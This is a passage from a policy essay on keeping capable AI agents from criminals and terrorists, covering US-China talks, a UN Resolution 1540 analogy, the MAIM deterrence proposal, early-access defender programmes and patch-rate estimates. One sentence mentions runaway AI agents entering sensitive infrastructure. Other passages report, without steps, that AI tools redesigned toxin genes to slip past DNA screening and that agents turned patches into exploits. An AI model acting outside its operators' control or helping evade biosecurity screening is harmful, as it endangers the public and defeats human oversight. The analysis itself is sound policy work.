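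| Meeting | Published by the governments or state media | Said by American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China: an AI dialogue | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both: an incident channel and an AI dialogue | A "shared vision" of common threats |
| Shenzhen, November | China: more communication on safety risks and human control | Joint guardrails; humans involved in major military operations |

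The leaders were more willing to make written statements about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in a joint declaration, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

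### What the incident channel could do

The channel could help prevent a crime from becoming an international crisis, though it would not stop criminals from getting models. Suppose a gang uses servers in Shenzhen and a Chinese open-weight model to shut down an American port. American officials might suspect the Chinese state. With a working channel, they could ask at once, and China could share what it knew about the servers or arrest the people who rented them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about a similar case in which runaway agents like OpenAI's get into sensitive infrastructure and neither government can assure the other that it was an accident.

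A government could also lie, or might not know what had happened. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* argues that leading companies in both countries do not give their governments the information the channel needs. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September sets no deadline for reporting. The main American testing agency, CAISI, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and some of the most skilled experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

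Those are gaps in what the governments know about large companies. They know even less about a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own chips, and would usually learn about the gang only from its victims.

### The interest both governments share

Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that terrorists who used AI to attack the United States or China could also threaten the other. The two economies also depend on each other, so a cyberattack on Chinese factories would hurt American companies that need Chinese parts, even if no American computers were attacked. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite two scholars who compare the global effects of such an attack to those of the COVID pandemic.

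Some Chinese experts make the same case. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy counts the spread of hacking and biological abilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and common definitions. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to assess terrorist misuse together.

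Their centre has held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander say these talks helped prepare the official meeting of May 2024. In 2026, the talks led to a Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. Officials can build on this report, but scholars cannot commit their governments, which would still have to agree on who should give up what to reduce the risks.

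Rival states have cooperated on security and crime before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping said that cooperation with the United States against drugs and online fraud had produced good results. The fraud example is encouraging because gangs use AI to commit fraud.

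A shared interest still doesn't guarantee that both sides will act on it. Suppose publishing a model brings a country $6 billion in business and influence, and criminals then use the model to do $10 billion of damage, half of it in each country. The publishing country gains $6 billion and loses $5 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion, while its rival loses $5 billion. If both countries publish such a model and the damage doubles, each gains $6 billion and loses $10 billion. Each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither published.

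The temptation is greater if one country has already published an equally dangerous model, because a second would add little damage. An agreement could solve the problem, but only if each government believed the other would keep to it.

A state may tolerate a criminal gang that attacks only foreigners, or hire it for espionage. Rival states' interests probably overlap most on stopping groups that threaten everyone, such as a cell trying to make a biological weapon, and least on stopping hackers who sometimes work for a government.

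### Why agreement is difficult

A serious promise to deny models to non-state actors would require China's companies to stop publishing their most capable ones, but Chinese leaders value the influence these models bring. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Free models are an obvious thing to offer them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, favours cooperation against cyberattacks and fraud but warns against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models.

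China's position may be changing. According to Delo, Beijing has sent officials from its cyberspace regulator and its economic planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If China limited releases for its own reasons, the United States would get much of what it wanted without a treaty. Each government could also announce that it would hold back certain models for as long as the other did the same.

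The United States has been reluctant to accept limits of its own. According to Global Times, Trump repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference where he announced the joint guardrails. In May, Bessent spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI and then rolling them out to the world. Cai writes that China would not accept a framework the US had defined alone. China would also want something in return, most obviously access to advanced chips, which Washington kept out of the September talks.

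*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as one of the main obstacles. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suspect Washington of using the talks to write rules that keep China behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced its rule on renting chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

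Allies can agree more easily than rivals. Days before Shenzhen, the US and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA. But the strongest open-weight models come from China, which did not sign, and its foreign ministry criticised the declaration as the work of a closed group.

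How hard an agreement would be to verify depends on what it required. A promise not to publish certain weights would be fairly easy to check, because other states could see the release. It would be much harder to check whether a government was protecting unpublished weights from theft, since inspectors cannot count copies of a file as they can missiles or chips. If the weights of a secret Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing network, Beijing could blame hackers, and Washington might be unable to prove that someone had leaked them on purpose.

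The two sides would also have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. A compute threshold would miss efficient models like Kimi K2.5. If the threshold were based on hacking tests instead, each government would have to let the other see its unreleased models or trust the other's test results.

### Would a resolution like the nuclear one work?

The UN Security Council has already required every country to keep one class of dangerous technology from non-state actors. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing on nuclear technology through a private network. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. It has three main requirements:

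- States must not support non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use such weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do so.
- They must account for and protect related materials, and control their export.

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, even those that never joined the treaties on these weapons. A committee collects reports on what each country has done and arranges help for those that need it. More than 180 countries have reported at least once. The committee cannot punish a country that does too little, although the Council could.

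Some of this would apply to AI. A terrorist group will not sign a treaty, but a resolution can require the government of the country where its members live to pass laws against them. Because every country has this duty, the group has fewer safe places to operate from. The Council's vote also shows that rivals who share a fear can agree to keep weapons from non-state actors, since several of the countries that voted for the resolution had nuclear weapons and gave up none of them.

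The resolution already covers some uses of AI. A person who develops a biological weapon breaks the laws it requires, whether they used an AI agent or a textbook. A drone specially designed to spread nerve gas counts as a means of delivery, though one that carries ordinary explosives does not. The resolution's controls also extend to technology on national control lists that could help design or produce these weapons. A country that put a model built to design pathogens on its list could therefore argue that the controls cover the model, but this reading is untested.

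The controls on materials are much harder to transfer:

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs uranium and large, expensive plants | Needs storage and an internet connection |
| After a theft | The owner has less than before | The owner still has everything |
| Detection | Gives off radiation; inspectors weigh and count it | An encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file |
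| Lawful private use | Limited, mostly at licensed sites | Widespread |
| After discovery | The authorities can seize it | Other copies remain |

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its accounting system can reveal when that much goes missing. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over three hours and leaves the original in place, so a similar inventory of model weights would not reveal the copy.

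AI models also differ from nuclear weapons in their uses. A government can ban private possession of nuclear weapons outright because citizens have no lawful use for them, but a hospital may look for flaws in its network with the same open-weight model that a gang uses to break in. A resolution on AI would therefore probably have to forbid particular acts, such as hacking or giving a criminal a modified model. Most countries already treat the worst of these acts as crimes.

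The biological part of Resolution 1540 is a closer comparison for AI than the nuclear part. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of a microbe from a small sample, and researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. Governments therefore license laboratories and restrict access to particular organisms. They could treat unpublished model weights the same way, with security standards for the companies that hold them and penalties for leaks.

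Such rules would not affect weights that anyone can already download. The drafters would also have to decide whether a government supports non-state actors when it lets a company publish a dangerous model. China and the US can each veto a resolution, so the Security Council could adopt a strict definition of support only if neither country objected.

### Denial backed by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the nuclear comparison to AI more broadly. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose that states deter each other from seizing control through AI, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", and compete in economic and military strength.

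Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the US and China have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, since neither wants terrorists to have capable AI. Their plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with export licences, inspections and chips that can confirm their own location. Laboratories would protect the weights of the most dangerous models from hackers and disloyal employees. Developers would build in safeguards against harmful requests and check the identity of customers who need dangerous abilities for legitimate work, such as research on viruses.

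The deterrence scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Because each country expects this, none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make deterrence more stable by agreeing on clear rules for escalation and building data centres away from cities.

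Critics of MAIM include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. A common objection is that a government may not see how close a rival is to a breakthrough, especially if the decisive step is a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because developers keep backups and can move their work elsewhere. A country that wrongly believed its rival was about to win could start a war by attacking first. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is much harder to mistake for something else.

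Even if Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked between states, it would not deter a ransomware gang, which has no large data centre to bomb and isn't seeking world dominance. The threat of sabotage could also make cooperation against gangs harder. A government that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to hide them, but a system for tracking chips depends on knowing where the chips are.

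The nonproliferation plan has a different weakness. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in April 2025 that any given ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, so a government that wants to keep it from others must control ever more people and computers. Limits on a few giant data centres may be acceptable, but few democracies would accept the surveillance needed to limit every office with a rack of chips. Her argument is supported by Z.ai's release of a model that could write working exploits, less than 18 months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

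Information security is probably the part of the plan that has held up best. A criminal group that stole unpublished weights could gain a capability months before open-weight models reached it. Preventing that theft requires no agreement with a rival, and companies in both countries already have a commercial reason to try.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing a narrower subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the convention's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, but did not decide whether it should be binding. The group was to report to the convention's review conference,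 scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Even a treaty adopted in November could not take effect until well into 2027, because under the convention's rules a new protocol enters into force six months after 20 countries have accepted it. The convention's members also usually decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In Geneva, Russia alone could have blocked the same text. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines, but the main military powers might not join.

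The draft elements the experts discussed in 2025 were mainly about what states should do. They would rule out autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, and require human judgement and control over the rest. The group's guiding principles of 2019 deal more directly with armed groups. Under these non-binding principles, countries that develop or buy such weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them.

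A protocol could still apply to armed groups. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars, and in countries that accepted it, the convention's restrictions bind every party to the conflict, including rebels. A new protocol could keep this scope or change it. If it kept this scope, a rebel commander who broke the rules could face prosecution, but a group that already murders civilians is unlikely to obey a ban on a particular kind of drone.

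To make these weapons harder to obtain, a protocol would need duties like those in Resolution 1540, such as laws against supplying armed groups and controls on specialised parts. These duties would be hard to apply to software, such as the code the Russian freelancers wrote for their drone swarm. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would not have affected the freelancers, since it concerns how the American and Chinese armed forces make decisions.

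## What can governments do if capable agents spread anyway?

Export controls, chip limits and an agreement with China might each delay the spread of capable agents, but none seems able to stop it. Governments can use the delay to prepare, for example by getting software flaws fixed before criminals have a model that can exploit them. American AI companies began giving defenders early access to their best models for this purpose in April 2026. The models have since found tens of thousands of possible flaws, far more than people have checked and fixed.

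### Using the delay

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls such a delay an adaptation buffer, a period in which only a few developers have a capability and everyone else can prepare for its spread. The buffer begins when it becomes clear what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when they can do it. Suppose a laboratory's tests show in January that its next model will write working exploits. The laboratory finishes the model in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Defenders then have eight months to prepare, but only five if nobody tests the model before April.

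Toner therefore supports better forecasting and limited measures to slow the spread, such as keeping new models private at first. She would use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive abilities into common security products and plan for recovery from large attacks. She offers these only as examples because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also accepts that a buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes public models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this in August 2026, when post-training alone more than doubled its model's scores on exploitation tests within two months.

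*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the possible preparations into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For example, arresting ransomware gangs makes an attack on a hospital less likely, patched software can make the attack fail, and good backups let the hospital reopen sooner if it succeeds. The paper presents such measures as a complement to controls on AI, which become harder to enforce as the number of developers grows.

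Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that a model often cannot determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be going to a customer or to a fraud victim, and an email filter or a bank's payment check is better placed to detect the fraud. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider nonproliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive.

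Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. The control fails if one copy of a model's weights leaks. With several defences, the next one may still stop an attacker who gets past the first. Three independent defences that each stop 70% of attacks would together let through 0.3³, or 2.7%, compared with 5% for a single defence that stops 95%. Real defences are rarely independent, however, since an attacker who steals an administrator's password may be able to switch off several at once.

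The main objection, as Stephen Downes summarises it, is that resilience requires action and money from many more people than nonproliferation does. A handful of companies can agree to hold back their model weights, but tens of thousands of water utilities have to repair their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this work. Their case also depends on having enough time. Toner is also pessimistic about society's chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years.

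### Harms that may allow no adequate defence

The case for delay is stronger in biology than in computing. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials was authorised almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. A lag of a few months would be too short to develop a vaccine, even if defenders knew which virus to expect.

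Delay can also reduce this risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year, once a certain model is public, that someone uses it to cause a pandemic. Publishing it two years later would remove about two percentage points of risk over any fixed period. Those two years would also allow time to stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, two of Toner's examples of possible preparations.

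This argument assumes that AI lets people succeed who would otherwise fail. In April 2025, Toner thought models could soon help novices make known pathogens, but the small trial with mid-2025 models found no sign that they helped novices with laboratory work.

Someone who wants to make a virus also needs materials, and DNA is one that governments can control. Most laboratories order it from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Screening works the same way however the customer got the design.

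President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to rules under which researchers with federal funding had to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. They missed the deadline. Even under the original rules, a customer with private money could look for a company that did not screen.

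Screening also has technical gaps. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign the genes of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After updates, the software caught most of the redesigned genes but not all. The team did not make the toxins, and many of the designs might not have worked. There seems to be no public count of dangerous orders that screening has stopped.

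### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, 12 companies, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, agreed to use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Mozilla found 271 flaws in a new version of its Firefox browser before releasing it. Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, but there seems to be no comparable public count of its results.

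Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 in its public ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 real ones. Anthropic had reported 5,083 of these to the software's maintainers, and the ledger showed 217 as fixed, or about 4%.

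People have to check each report, and there are too few people to do it. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them, and released a tool that let maintainers sort through findings themselves. This shifts the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he confirmed six as minor ones.

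Garrity's count probably understates what the programme has achieved. Mozilla alone found more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger evidently leaves out much of what companies find and fix in their own products. He also objects that attackers are using almost none of the flaws from Glasswing, but that could mean that the programme is succeeding or that it found only unimportant flaws.

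Some evidence suggests that attackers would find the same flaws by themselves. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that an AI tool had already found. The developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### The US Treasury, banks and CISA

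Mythos Preview also alarmed the US Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting in April to make sure the banks were preparing for AI-driven attacks, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

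In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity. CISA has since added a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). If ten banks use AI to scan the same program and find the same flaw, its maintainer should get one report instead of ten, though someone still has to write the fix.

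Experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to repair first, according to Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. Participation is voluntary, and a lawyer quoted by Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warns that a bank that reports its flaws could attract regulators or lawsuits. When Gold Eagle started, Congress had authorised the main legal protections for sharing such information only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

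CISA has also had to do more with fewer people, having lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That year, the White House proposed cutting its budget by $491 million. The cuts matter most to organisations with no security team of their own. For example, CISA runs free scans for flaws in water utilities' internet-facing systems, while a large bank can pay a private company to do this.

### How much would still be exposed?

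AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking by four to seven months. Data on repair times give a rough idea of how many computers would still have a given flaw after that period.

The security company Qualys has tracked how quickly its customers repair flaws that CISA lists as already in use by attackers. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. In the most recent year of data, ending in October 2025, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) reports that organisations eventually closed 91.1%, leaving about 9% open. KBI.Media's *Qualys TRU Research Finds Manual Remediation Can’t Keep up* gives another Qualys measure, in which 12% were still open 90 days after attackers first used the flaw. Roughly 9% to 12% would therefore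 still be exposed after four to seven months.

That estimate applies if a repair is available from the first day. When a laboratory's model finds a new flaw, the software's maker has to write a repair first, which uses up part of the lag. The table applies the Qualys figures to the time that remains:

| Maker publishes a repair after | Exposed with a 4-month lag | Exposed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
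| No delay | 9–12% | 9–12% |
| 3 months | About 35% | 9–12% |
| 6 months | 100% | About 35% |

Many flaws still have no repair by the time open-weight models catch up. If a share f of the flaws has a published repair, and a share s of machines has not installed it, the total exposure is (1 − f) + f × s, assuming that each flaw affects the same number of machines. In Glasswing's ledger f is 4%, so with s at 10% the exposure would be about 96%. If maintainers had repaired 90% of the flaws, it would be 19%. Installing updates faster achieves little until maintainers can produce more of them.

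The Qualys figures are probably optimistic for flaws found by AI, because organisations hurry to repair a flaw when CISA warns that attackers are already using it. They had repaired only 12.1% of cases involving such flaws before the warning. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, which covers flaws of every kind, finds close to 54% still open after 120 days, even though it leaves out flaws that nobody ever repaired.

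Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list had been fully repaired across 13,000 organisations, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys' figure of 91.1% is probably higher because it counts individual cases closed rather than flaws fully repaired. A company that updates 99 of its 100 servers has closed 99% of the cases but has not fully repaired the flaw, and an attacker may need only the remaining server. If each of ten machines has an independent 10% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

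The workload is also growing quickly. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Organisations don't need to treat every flaw as urgent, since only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued during the year were on CISA's list. But that share may rise as exploits become easier to write.

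Patches can also help attackers. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation in which an AI agent turns a newly published patch into a working attack without human help. In November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Based on the Qualys figures, more than a third of machines would still have been exposed four weeks later.

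### Banks, hospitals and water systems

Average repair times hide large differences between organisations. There seem to be no recent public repair times for banks, hospitals and water systems, so these numbers are only illustrative. If an organisation repairs half of its remaining flaws every m days, the share still open after t days is 2^(−t/m). A bank that halves its open flaws every 15 days would have about 0.4% left after four months, while a hospital that takes 120 days to do so would have 49% left after four months and 29% after seven.

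In this example, three more months of delay would help the hospital far more than the bank. Controls that slow the spread of capable models therefore give the most help to organisations that repair their systems slowly, provided that a repair exists and they keep working on it.

Large banks have security teams and spare systems on which to test updates, but many water utilities are small and have nobody who works full-time on security. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and it cannot easily switch off equipment that patients depend on. Delaying an update is sometimes sensible, because updates can fail. In April 2026, a Microsoft update put some Windows servers into a restart loop, according to Help Net Security.

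Some old devices will never receive a security fix. The halving formula doesn't cover these devices, but operators can still protect them. A hospital can move an old scanner to a separate network that attackers cannot reach from its email system. A water utility can train its staff to run the pumps by hand. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they don't depend on fixing flaws before open-weight models can find them.

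Gold Eagle's early work seems to favour financial institutions, according to National Law Review. Protecting payments is reasonable, because a payments outage would also hurt hospitals and water companies. But large banks could pay for much of this work themselves, while public money would probably fund repairs at a rural hospital that otherwise would not happen.

### Action against the services attackers still need

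Even a gang with a capable model usually needs other people's services. It may use a hosted model for some of the work, attack from rented servers, buy stolen passwords and need a way to collect the ransom. Companies and police can disrupt each of these without controlling the model.

Cutting off stolen accounts is a good first step, because the known gangs relied on them heavily. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to sell access to its AI service, and a court let the company seize a website central to the scheme. Owners of hosted models can also give keys spending limits and short lifetimes, so that a thief gains less from each one. But stolen logins are plentiful. Help Net Security describes a criminal marketplace that sells data from infected computers along with AI-written profiles of the computers' owners.

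Hosting companies can shut down servers used in attacks, and checks on cloud customers would help police find out who rented them. But some hosts deliberately ignore complaints. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one of them, the Russian company Zservers, for serving the ransomware gang LockBit. Sanctions make hosting more expensive and less reliable for gangs, but a gang can move to another host or attack from computers it has hijacked.

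Police can also seize ransom payments. After the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin in 2021, American investigators recovered 63.7 of them from an account the hackers had moved the money to. Such seizures reduce what a gang can expect to earn, but they do nothing against a spy, or an activist like the one who published stolen data about members of a political movement, because neither wants a ransom.

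All of this becomes harder when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can then detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the model is for. Banning an account comes too late if the customer has already used a hosted model to build a system that runs without that model, as the consultant in Mali did.

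Police can still find such a group through its servers, its payments or its members' mistakes, but they will usually learn of it only after an attack. If the group operates from a country that protects it, police may identify its members but be unable to arrest them.
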